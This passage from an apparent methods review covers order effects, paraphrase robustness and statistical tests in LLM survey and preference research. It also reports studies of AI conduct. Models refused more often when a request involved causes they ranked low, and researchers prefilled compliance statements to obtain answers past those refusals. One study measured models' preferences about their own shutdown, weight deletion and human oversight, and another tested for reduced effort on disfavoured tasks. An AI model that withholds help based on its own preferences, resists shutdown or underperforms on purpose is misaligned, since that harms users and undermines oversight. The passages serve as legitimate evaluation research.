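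An overall rate can also stay stable while the answers to individual items change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives an example from a test of social bias in which a model can answer or abstain. Using one rotation instead of all three changed the overall abstention rate by 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8 percent of the items switched between an answer and an abstention when the options moved. One rotation is therefore enough to compare overall abstention rates, but a claim about a single item needs all three.

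Models that write their answers may also change them when the same question is repeated. Ok and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna the same questions twice with the options in the same order, and 16.8 percent of its answers changed. When they reordered the options, 21.0 percent changed. Without the repeat, a researcher might have attributed the full 21.0 percent to option order.

### Counting variants as evidence

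Permutation designs produce many answers, but these are not all separate pieces of evidence. Blumer and colleagues compared 200 pairs of names in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, which gave 20,000 answers per model. If these answers were independent, a win rate of 50.7 percent for one kind of name would already differ significantly from chance.

But the 100 answers about one pair are all about the same two names. If a model prefers Olivia to Dorothy, it will probably choose Olivia under most of the wordings, so the hundredth answer adds little to the first ten. In the extreme case, where all 100 answers agree for every pair, the researcher has in effect only 200 results, and the win rate has to reach about 57 percent to be significant. Blumer and colleagues therefore calculated one win rate per pair and based their tests on the number of pairs. Each name appears in two pairs,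 so even those 200 results are not entirely independent.

A shuffle test also has to keep results grouped by question. *Maya a1* (2026) tests whether the accuracy of several decision models depends on the correct option's position, using 270 questions, each with 12 options in 24 random orderings. The researchers first subtract each question's average accuracy, because every question uses the same 24 orderings and an uneven set could make some positions look harder than others. They then shuffle the results 2,000 times, only among orderings of the same question, and check how often the positions differ as much as they did in the real data. For the model Laya, accuracy varied by 10.1 percentage points between positions, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 shuffles produced a variation that large.

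A survey researcher can run the same test by choosing one answer option per question, such as "Strongly agree", and recording whether the model picked it. Shuffling answers between questions would be a mistake because it would mix the effect of position with differences between the questions.

### When simulated people share the same wording

The problem gets worse when a survey uses simulated people, or personas, because adding more of them appears to add independent respondents. In May 2026, Helm and Priebe studied such surveys in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They gave ten Mistral and Qwen models profiles of 100 shoppers that included details such as age, job and income. Each persona read a customer's message about wanting sneakers or boots, then said yes or no to buying the product. A Mistral model wrote 50 versions of the sneaker message and 25 of the boot message.

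Two common tests for such data are the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The sign test counts how many personas prefer each message and checks whether coin tosses could plausibly produce the same split. The Wilcoxon test also uses the size of each persona's preference. Both assume that the personas' differences are independent.

The personas' results aren't independent if all the personas read the same wordings. One phrase may make nearly every persona more willing to buy. If the sneaker messages happen to include more such phrases than the boot messages, most personas will lean towards sneakers for the same accidental reason, and the sign test will count each of them as separate support.

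Helm and Priebe measured how often this leads to false results by splitting the sneaker messages into two groups and testing them against each other. Both groups describe the same product, so a test at the 5 percent level should find a difference about 5 percent of the time. The table shows how often each test found a difference with ten wordings per group and five answers from each persona to each wording.

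| Model | Sign test, 10 personas | Sign test, 50 personas | Shuffle test, 50 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 21% | 56% | 5% |
| Ministral 8B | 20% | 56% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 71% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32% | 71% | 5% |

Adding personas made the sign test worse because it reduced the noise around the difference between the two groups of wordings, and the test then counted that difference as a preference between products. With other numbers of personas, wordings and repeats, the false alarm rates of the sign and Wilcoxon tests rose above 80 percent.

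The shuffle test avoids this by treating each pair of wordings, instead of each persona, as one piece of evidence. It works in four steps:

1. Pair each wording of one message with a wording of the other, and calculate the difference in the share of yes answers, averaged over all the personas.
2. Average these differences to get the overall result.
3. Randomly reverse the sign of each pair's difference, as if the two messages had swapped names, and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times.
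4. Count how often the reshuffled average is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

If the messages are equally persuasive, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the reshuffled averages show what chance alone would produce. An effect that a wording has on all the personas affects only one difference, so the test counts it once, not 50 times.

The paper's model, as printed, does not explain why the sign test fails. In the model, a wording changes the answers to both messages by the same amount, so its effect would cancel when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The experiment used different wordings for the two messages, so the effects didn't cancel, and the false alarms in the table are real. For the same reason, a researcher who compares two groups of personas should show both groups the same orderings, so that any order effect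 they share cancels.

The exact test also needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 5 percent level. With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign signs to the differences. Even if all five differences point the same way, two of those assignments (all positive and all negative) are as extreme as the result, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six wordings, the minimum falls to 2/64, or about 0.03.

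Helm and Priebe recommend using more wordings and fewer repeats when the total number of queries is fixed. With 50 Ministral 8B personas, the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots 16 percent of the time with five wordings and 20 repeats, and 67 percent of the time with 20 wordings and five repeats. Some of that gain must come from the lower minimum p-value. The advice is still sound, because repeating a wording can't show how much the result depends on it.

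There are too few orderings to use the same procedure on them. The four rotations of a four-option question give only 16 sign patterns, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.125. To compare two models over a whole survey, a researcher can first average each model's results over the orderings, then calculate one difference per question and reverse the signs of those differences. With 50 separate questions, the minimum p-value is small enough not to matter, and each question counts once however many orderings went into its average.

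## Does the preference survive paraphrase and a change of question format?

A permutation design changes the order of the options but not the wording of the question. Suppose a model gives "important" a probability of 0.8 under every ordering when the question reads "How important is religion in your life?", and 0.3 under every ordering when it reads "How unimportant or important is religion in your life?" Neither wording produces any flips, but the adjusted response favors "important" with the first wording and "unimportant" with the second.

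Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, put both questions and two other versions to PaLM, a 2022 Google model. In a similar test of LaMDA, another Google model, the answers to a question about family changed with the choice of "important", "not important" or "unimportant" in its wording. Her benchmark therefore averages a model's answers over a set of paraphrases of each World Values Survey question.

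A single result can disappear under paraphrase even when most answers stay the same. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores across languages on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further right on the economic axis in one language than in another with the official statements, but the gap was −0.031 with paraphrased ones. With all models pooled, agreement between the answers to the two versions was still at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) hold that a model must answer consistently across formulations before it can be said to have a political bias, let alone a worldview.

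### Writing paraphrases and checking them

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases and then check them by hand. Rupprecht and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash replace five words of a question with synonyms in one version and rephrase the whole question in another. They then read all the results and corrected errors, though they say several independent raters would have been better.

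Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, tested models on 100 everyday choices, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. They swapped the options, turned "better" into "worse", did both at once, and replaced words with near-synonyms. They kept a substitution only if the two words were close on a standard measure of word similarity. Eighteen independent raters then compared a sample of eight rewrites with the originals. A majority judged each rewrite about as broad as its original, but about one in five individual ratings disagreed. The raters judged only breadth, which is a weaker test than whether two questions mean the same thing.

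A change of format can alter the question more than a paraphrase does. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* describes how a model turned multiple-choice questions into agreement scales. "Who is the scientist?", with Sandra and David as candidates, became "David is the scientist", rated from 1 to 4. Choosing David in the first version rules out Sandra, but a model that agrees with the second might agree just as strongly that Sandra is the scientist.

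Paraphrases that all ask a question in the same direction can also miss a bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tests whether models say that taking an action, such as using a tool, would be wise. The models' cautious leaning also appeared with wordings such as "appropriate" and "makes sense", so it did not depend on the word "wise". But only seven of 16 models kept the direction of their leaning under all three reversed wordings, which asked, for example, whether the action would be a mistake. For some of the other models, the answers to the reversed wordings did not allow a usable estimate. Like Huang's crossed symmetrization, reversed wordings help separate a judgment from a tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

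A paraphrase test also needs a control that changes the meaning, because a model that always picks the first option would pass any paraphrase test. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) includes such a control in a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical dilemmas. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each phrase that expressed a value, changing between 20 and 100 percent of the words. The models departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9 percent of trials, which did not differ significantly from the 3 percent when the prompt stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the ethical meaning of the case, the rate rose sharply. For dilemmas like these, the exact wording seems to have little effect on strong models' decisions.

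### Crossing wording with order

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, were among the first to average over both wording and order. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate. One question template asked the model to answer A or B, another asked it to repeat the action it would take, and a third asked whether it would take one action rather than the other. They used each template with the actions in both orders, which made six question forms per scenario.

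The adjusted response for an action a is then

P̄(a) = w₁P₁(a) + w₂P₂(a) + … + w₆P₆(a),

where P₁ to P₆ are its probabilities under the six forms and the weights w add up to 1. Scherrer and colleagues used equal weights, but they point out that this is the analyst's choice and can change the result. Suppose a model chooses to refuse a request with a probability of 0.9 under the first two templates and 0.3 under the third, regardless of order. The equal-weight average is 0.70. A researcher who gave the third template more than two thirds of the weight would get an average below one half and report the opposite preference. Option positions have a natural set of weights, because no position deserves more than another. Wordings don't, since nobody knows how often users would phrase the question each way.

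Scherrer and colleagues therefore report how much a model's answers differ between forms. Their consistency score is 1 minus the average KL divergence of the six distributions from their mean. This divergence equals the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, which also distinguishes a model that always answers A from one with no preference. With two actions, the score ranges from 0 to 1, and the hypothetical model above would score 0.73. Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in the clear-cut scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But some were uncertain even in clear-cut scenarios because their answers changed with the form of the question.

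Testing each wording in both orders matters because an order effect measured with one wording may not hold for another. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose between political proposals as simulated participants from several countries. The researchers then added words explaining the ends of the scale used to describe each participant's political position. The model's consistency between the two orders rose from 0.689 to 0.745 for Chile, but fell from 0.759 to 0.625 for France and from 0.737 to 0.569 for Brazil.

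Combining every one of four wordings with every one of four rotations of the options takes 16 prompts. A smaller design pairs each wording with a different rotation, which takes four prompts and still puts every option in every position once. This is enough to compute an average, but not to tell whether a change came from the wording or the order.

In a robustness check, *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) rewords a question about supporting online content and also reverses its five-point scale, so the check can't show how much of the difference in answers came from the wording. After recoding, the answers for tweets differed by 1.05 points on average, and 71 percent were within one point of each other. Two sets of random answers would differ by 1.6 points on average, with 52 percent within one point, so the models did better than chance, but not by a wide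 margin.

### Sixty-two questions from the World Values Survey

Rupprecht and colleagues tested wording and reversal both separately and together. They used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, excluding those about the respondent's background. Nine instruction-tuned models answered each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, for 167,400 simulated interviews. The alterations included paraphrases, reversed scales, three kinds of typing error, scales with or without a middle option, and a plea not to refuse.

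The bias towards the last option appeared in all nine models. For Llama 3.1 8B, an option's share rose more than twentyfold when reversing the scale moved it from first place to last. The option must have started below a 5 percent share, so the change in percentage points may look less dramatic than the ratio. As in the depression questionnaire, the last option also had the highest number, so it is unclear whether its position or its number caused the bias.

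To measure robustness, the researchers counted the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often matched on more than half the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B matched on fewer than 5 percent. A model whose answers vary will often fail this test even when the prompt stays the same. If it picks one of two options 90 percent of the time, two batches of 25 answers will match exactly only about 19 percent of the time. Small models gave more varied answers, so part of their apparent fragility was probably sampling noise. A second batch of answers to the original questions would have shown how large that part was.

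This problem has less effect on comparisons between changes to the same model's prompts. Paraphrasing usually reduced robustness more than replacing words with synonyms did, and models were generally less robust on longer scales. Every model except Phi-3.5-mini, eight of the nine, was least robust when the researchers paraphrased the question and reversed the options together.

Two changes together should alter more answers than one, even if their effects are independent. If 60 percent of questions survived a paraphrase and 60 percent survived a reversal, independent effects would leave 36 percent surviving both. The ranking of conditions alone doesn't show whether the models did worse than independence would predict. The reversal may also have differed between the two conditions. The plain reversal kept the number 1 at the top, but the appendix describes a combined version that began with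 "4-Not important at all", which suggests that each number moved with its words.

### Other scales, labels and reply formats

Psychologists use the term parallel-forms reliability for agreement between different versions of the same test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends measuring it separately from test-retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. A model can give the same answer on every run of a prompt and still give a different one when a comma or label in the prompt is changed.

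Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, applied this standard to 1,235 opinion questions from OpinionQA. They wrote five reworded answer scales for each question and tried six orderings and four ways of labelling the options. They tested eight open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Some base models reversed their opinion on a question when only its presentation changed. They attribute the base models' instability to a preference for early options, sensitivity to labels, and badly formatted replies.

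Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half, so the typical distance of an answer from the average fell by about 29 percent. The instruction-tuned models were also more likely to treat differently worded scales as equivalent. They became even more consistent when the researchers removed the labels from randomly ordered options. Kandlinger and colleagues suggest that labels create an extra step in which the model can attach a symbol to the wrong answer. That fits the evidence that many models' answers depend more on an option's letter than on its line. Reordering is still necessary without labels, because the list still has a first and a last line. Six orderings can't put each of four options in every position equally often, since six isn't a multiple of four.

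The way researchers read the answer can matter as much as the labels. *Survey Response Generation* compares four versions of each question, with the options as full text or behind letters, and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how consistently simulated American and German respondents answered across these versions, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

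| How the researchers obtained the answer | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model can write only a permitted answer | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model answers freely, then classifies its own reply | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

With first-token readout, the largest models looked no more stable than the smallest. With either form of written answer, they were much more stable.

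Multiple choice may also exaggerate the effect of loaded words. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses contested terms favoured by one side or the other on six political issues and measures how far ten models' positions shift. On questions about the United States, positions shifted by 0.97 points with multiple choice and 0.58 with open answers, and the results for Britain and Australia were similar. However, open answers often contain qualifications, which may have pulled their scores towards the middle.

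### How generalisability theory works

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, can help researchers decide whether a few paraphrases and formats are enough. It treats any score as one of many a researcher could have collected. Researchers use it to divide the variation in scores among its sources, and then predict how well an average would generalise to new conditions.

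Suppose several examiners mark the same essays. Some essays are better than others, some examiners are stricter than others, and examiners also disagree about particular essays. Strictness lowers all of an examiner's marks equally and leaves the ranking of the essays alone. Disagreement about particular essays changes the ranking, but it matters less when the researcher averages over more examiners. The generalisability coefficient for n examiners is

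G = V(essays) / [V(essays) + V(disagreement)/n],

where V stands for variance. If both variances are 4, one examiner gives a coefficient of 4/8 = 0.5, and four examiners give 4/5 = 0.8. A coefficient near 1 means that a new group of examiners would rank the essays in almost the same way.

A study of language models can treat questions like essays and prompts like the examiners who grade them. *Measured or Real?* (2026) does this with a science test, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of solved examples. For every model, a single combination gave a coefficient of at most 0.65 for question difficulty. Averaging over all 32 gave at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance.

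### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used the theory to examine a disagreement between earlier studies. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences in large models. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck gave models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, and found coherent preferences in only 10.4 percent of model-category combinations. The two teams used different models, outcomes and prompts, so any of these could explain the difference.

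In August 2026, Hung used five prompt formats to measure eight models' preferences about the same 15 outcomes. The outcomes concern the possible welfare of AI systems and include shutdown, keeping memories between conversations, and being able to leave a distressing conversation. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict such a choice. Two others offered points for accepting an outcome at increasing intensity, described in numbers or in words, and Hung recorded the intensity at which the model stopped taking the points. The last asked how much of one outcome was worth how much of another. Hung ran each format five times, which produced 11,400 answers to score.

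Three models returned too many unusable answers for the main analysis, which needed a complete set of scores. The other five were GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung put all the scores on a common scale and divided their variance as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Some outcomes score higher with all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
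| An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| A model differs from the others on an outcome, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| A model differs from the others on an outcome only with some instruments | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Repeated runs differ | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The third and fourth rows are the easiest to confuse. Suppose we compare two models' preference for free time. If the first model scores higher than the second by the same amount with every instrument, the difference belongs in the third row. If it scores higher when choosing between outcomes but lower when collecting points, the difference belongs in the fourth.

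The 87.6 percent in Hung's main finding compares only these two rows:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

This ratio means that 87.6 percent of the variation in how the models' preferences differ depends on the instrument. The two rows used to calculate it make up only about a fifth of the total variance, so instruments do not explain 87.6 percent of the answers. The ratio also excludes preferences that all five models share, which belong in the first row. The same kind of ratio for the first two rows is 0.3124 / (0.3124 + 0.1883), or 62 percent, so the shared ranking also depended on the instrument, but less.

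Some dependence would appear by chance even if every instrument measured the same thing. Hung simulated 200 such studies and got an average of 27.8 percent and a maximum of 44.2 percent. The real figure is far higher, and it stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 percent when Hung removed individual instruments, individual models, or a group of four outcomes that fitted one instrument poorly.

### Where 0.348 and 38 come from

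To calculate the generalisability coefficient for a model's distinctive ranking of the outcomes, Hung divided the fourth row by the five instruments and the last row by the 25 combinations of instrument and run:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

One run with one instrument would give a coefficient of 0.051. Doubling the number of runs from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.516. A study would need about 38 instruments with five runs each to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

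That number depends heavily on the small variance in the third row, which comes from only five models. If the true variance were twice as large and the others stayed the same, the study would need 19 instruments, and if it were half as large, 75. The estimate also assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as these five did. Two of the five, choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice, gave average rankings with a correlation of 0.99. The rankings from choices had almost no relation to those from the points task with numbers.

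A low coefficient can also mean that the models are alike. The calculation measures differences between models, so if all five had the same firm preferences, the third row and the coefficient would both be zero. The five models that Hung kept resembled one another, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 in their average rankings. The three excluded models, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, were less similar, though Hermes gave so many unusable answers that its ranking may be mostly noise. The coefficient of 0.348 is good evidence that these instruments can't reliably distinguish the five models, but weaker evidence that no single model has a stable preference.

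The results also varied by outcome. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for deleting a model's weights, reducing its computing power, keeping its memories and leaving a distressing conversation. Hung concludes only that the instruments detected no stable difference between models on these four outcomes, not that models are indifferent to them.

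Each instrument had a single wording, so the study can't separate the effect of a format from the effect of its wording. The formats also set different tasks, and a model might consistently choose one outcome when asked directly but not give up points for it. Similarly, people don't always pay for what they say they prefer. Hung's figures therefore show what happens when the task changes, not the effect of a paraphrase or a new option order.

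### From survey answers to written replies

A stronger test compares models' survey answers with their behavior outside surveys. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) moved toward this by using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. It found large models relatively consistent, but even the open-ended questions asked the model directly for its view.

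Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a task less like a survey. (This Song is not the one who worked with Gupta on reversed personality scales.) They first gave eight open models two values questionnaires and two personality questionnaires, presenting each scale in both directions and averaging the scores. They then tested the models on 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Human raters had already shown which values and traits went with which replies. If a model gave high probabilities to replies associated with kindness, for example, it scored high on kindness.

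The two values questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the rankings from the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. The two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, but only at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. Averaging over scale directions did not make the questionnaires good predictors of the replies.

The replies may be a poor measure of values. Song and colleagues checked this with the human raters, whose questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they identified with. But the raters judged the content of the replies, whereas the probability a model assigns to a text also depends on its length and style. The gap between the two methods remained after correcting for length. Style is harder to rule out, and models may also behave differently when they write their own replies.

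The researchers suspected that models recognise what a questionnaire is testing, so they rewrote the statements to make this less obvious, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the share of the variation in answers explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 percent. In the values questionnaire it fell from 53 to 43 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Recognition is a plausible explanation for the first result, but the rewritten statements may also have measured something slightly different. A talkative person might not talk for that long, and the new statement sounds less flattering.

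### Donations, refusals and performance

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 entities to which someone might donate. The researchers asked each model about all 2,556 pairs, balanced the order of the options, and converted the choices into a ranking. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, so these preferences survived the change from pairwise choices to direct ranking.

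In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to support. The correlations between the models' recommendations and their stated preferences were between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, they were between 0.80 and 0.91. The preferences therefore carry over to advice, but choosing the better of two charities is still close to the original question. A model could also base both answers on an entity's reputation, without the preference causing the advice.

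Refusals are a less direct test. In the main experiment, the researchers made the models begin their replies with a statement of compliance to get usable advice. Without that statement, all five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Someone asking about a cause that a model ranks low might therefore get less help without knowing why.

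Preferences had much less influence on the models' performance. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, one showed some evidence of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent.

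On longer tasks that involved web searches or computer security, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model. They compared only the five most and five least preferred entities, and had too few trials to detect a difference as small as the one on the reading questions. They would probably have detected a large loss of effort on disfavoured causes.

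## Do stronger models still change their answers with the order?

Many of the largest order effects so far come from small or old models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. If order effects were limited to such models, researchers using stronger models could stop reordering options.

On exams, stronger models change far fewer answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed 0.5 to 6.2 percent of their answers, while small models changed 25 to 30 percent. Ok and colleagues also found that how often a model changes its answers correlates with its accuracy and its uncertainty.

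The LSAT researchers attributed the small models' changes to chance, because shuffling produced about as many new right answers as new wrong ones. But position bias could also produce that balance. A model that favours A gains a right answer when shuffling moves the correct option to A, and loses one when shuffling moves it away from A. Repeating the questions in the same order would have shown how many answers change by chance.

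Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct option at A for every question in one run, then at B, C and D in three others. The table gives the accuracy gap between each model's best and worst runs, in percentage points, when it answered directly and when the prompt told it to think step by step.

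| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The smallest model has the largest gap, but size explains little of the remaining variation. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap for direct answers than Qwen3-8B.

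The gaps were often larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's stayed below 4 points in all five languages. If option order affects survey answers in the same way, it could explain part of a difference between a model's English and Chinese answers.

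Ok and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy under two orderings can differ by no more than its flip rate. The accuracy gap is therefore only a minimum for the flip rate, so many answers can change even when the gap is small.

### The ceiling effect

A position habit has little effect on a model's answers when the model knows the right one, just as a strong stance hid the pull towards one answer in Huang's formula. Suppose an option gains 1 in log-odds when it comes first and loses 1 when it comes second. A model that prefers the right answer by 5 chooses it 99.8 percent of the time when it comes first and 98.2 percent when it comes second. If the preference is only 0.5, the model chooses it 82 percent of the time when it comes first and 38 percent when it comes second.

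High accuracy also limits the flip rate. If a model is right 97 percent of the time on 100 four-option questions under a cyclic design, 12 of its 400 answers are wrong. A question can flip only if at least one of its answers is wrong, so at most 12 questions can flip.

In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, using every ordering of each question's options. Position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy in a subject was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. In weaker models, accuracy fell steadily as the right answer moved from A to D, while in a narrow range of stronger models it dropped mainly at D.

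Frontier models score above that band on MMLU, and Tamba argues that finding no bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased". The band's exact limits probably depend on the size of the test. The 24,000 prompts are enough for about 50 questions per subject and model under all 24 orderings, or 1,200 answers. At 96 percent accuracy, only 48 of those answers would be wrong, which leaves few errors to analyse. A larger test might detect bias at higher accuracy.

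Models below the band can also change their answers with the order, even when no bias is detected. The smaller of the two models that Khan and colleagues tested falls below the band, and 42 percent of its answers differed between two orderings.

Researchers can also get around the ceiling by hiding the questions, so that models can't rely on knowing the answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models this way, showing them only the four options from each of 400 legal multiple-choice items, with the correct option in each position in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent expected from a model with no position preference. The rate was 9.8 percent when Cyrillic letters labeled the options and 9.0 percent when digits did, so the model was avoiding the first position rather than the letter A. Amazon's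 Nova Pro also avoided the first option, though less strongly.

These results suggest that at least some capable models have a position bias that normally doesn't show because they know the answer. The results also differ from those for older open models, where an option's letter usually affected the answer more than its position in the list.

### Choices without a right answer

Order matters most when two options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports this for economic choices, where position bias was concentrated on pairs that the model valued almost equally. Opinion questions have no right answer, but a model may still favor one option, such as saying that honesty matters, as strongly as it favors its answer to an exam question. Its position bias would then not show in either answer. A survey's flip rate therefore depends heavily on which questions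 are included, and a model's exam results predict it poorly.

Order has little effect on some choices of taste. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had models and people choose songs displayed in random order across 48 positions. Most models chose almost evenly across the positions, and the people showed a stronger position bias than the models. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten answers, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures, and found only weak position effects. But it pooled the answers of all the models, so one model's preference for early options could cancel another's preference for late ones.

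Order can also have a strong effect in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models given as many as 160 options mostly chose from the early part of the list, and this tendency was strongest in small models. It persisted when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so the models weren't simply choosing low numbers. Longer lists may leave models less certain, too. In *Consider, Then Choose*, the share of questions on which a model was almost sure of one option fell from 82 to 43 percent as the number of options rose from 2 to 20.

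Recent models show some of their highest flip rates when they compare similar texts. In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) launched in April, models judge two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model reversed its verdict on 45 percent of the pairs that the benchmark counts as decisive, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66 percent.

A model that picked a version at random each time would reverse its verdict on half the pairs. The median rate could therefore include a lot of random variation, but GPT-5.4's rate is too high for chance alone, so position must have affected its verdicts. Judging texts also differs from answering a survey, and two versions of one story are more alike than most survey options. Still, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its choice on nearly half the pairs of personal qualities in Yazan's study, so high rates aren't limited to nearly identical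 texts.

The direction of the order effect can depend on the format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the last option on yes-or-no questions and forced choices, but towards the first option, by up to 15.8 percentage points, when it restated its view in an open format. A correction estimated from one format could therefore worsen the bias in another.

### A small model and GPT-6-sol

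Survey results seem to show that a recent model is much less affected by option order than a small one. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the scale moved the small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6-sol answer Korean policy surveys as 640 simulated people. Its answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 points with the options in random order.

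The 0.20 measures how far the model's answers moved, while the change from 31 to 33 measures how much farther they ended up from the human answers. The answers can move a long way without changing that distance. For example, if half of all people support a policy, a model with 80 percent support in one order and 20 percent in the other is 30 points away from the human answer both times.

Here, the shares for individual questions didn't move that far. The table gives the percentage favouring the first of two contrasting policies. Jang and colleagues calculated this from each simulated person's top two choices, and left out a question about housing because very few simulated people chose either policy.

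| Policies compared | People | GPT-6-sol, original order | GPT-6-sol, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 68 | 95 | 97 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 54 | 71 | 76 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Renewables or recycling technology | 51 | 94 | 95 |
| Flexible work or higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 89 | 92 |
| Childcare support or better teaching | 58 | 91 | 88 |
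| Tax benefits or cash support | 56 | 9 | 9 |

The largest change was eight points, on climate strategy. But this comparison probably understates the order effect, because the random-order figure is an average over many orders. If support were 60 percent in one order, 40 percent in its reverse and in between for the others, the random-order average would be about 50 percent. The table would then show a 10-point change, even though the two opposite orders differ by 20 points.

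The shares also don't show how many simulated people changed their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Where nearly all agree, as on renewables, a ceiling effect may also hide a tendency to choose options by their position.

For GPT-6-sol, which options were offered mattered much more than their order. Its support for renewables over recycling technology was 12 percent when Jang and colleagues gave it only the two contrasting policies, and 94 percent when they used the original list of eight options.

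### The same questions in eight orders

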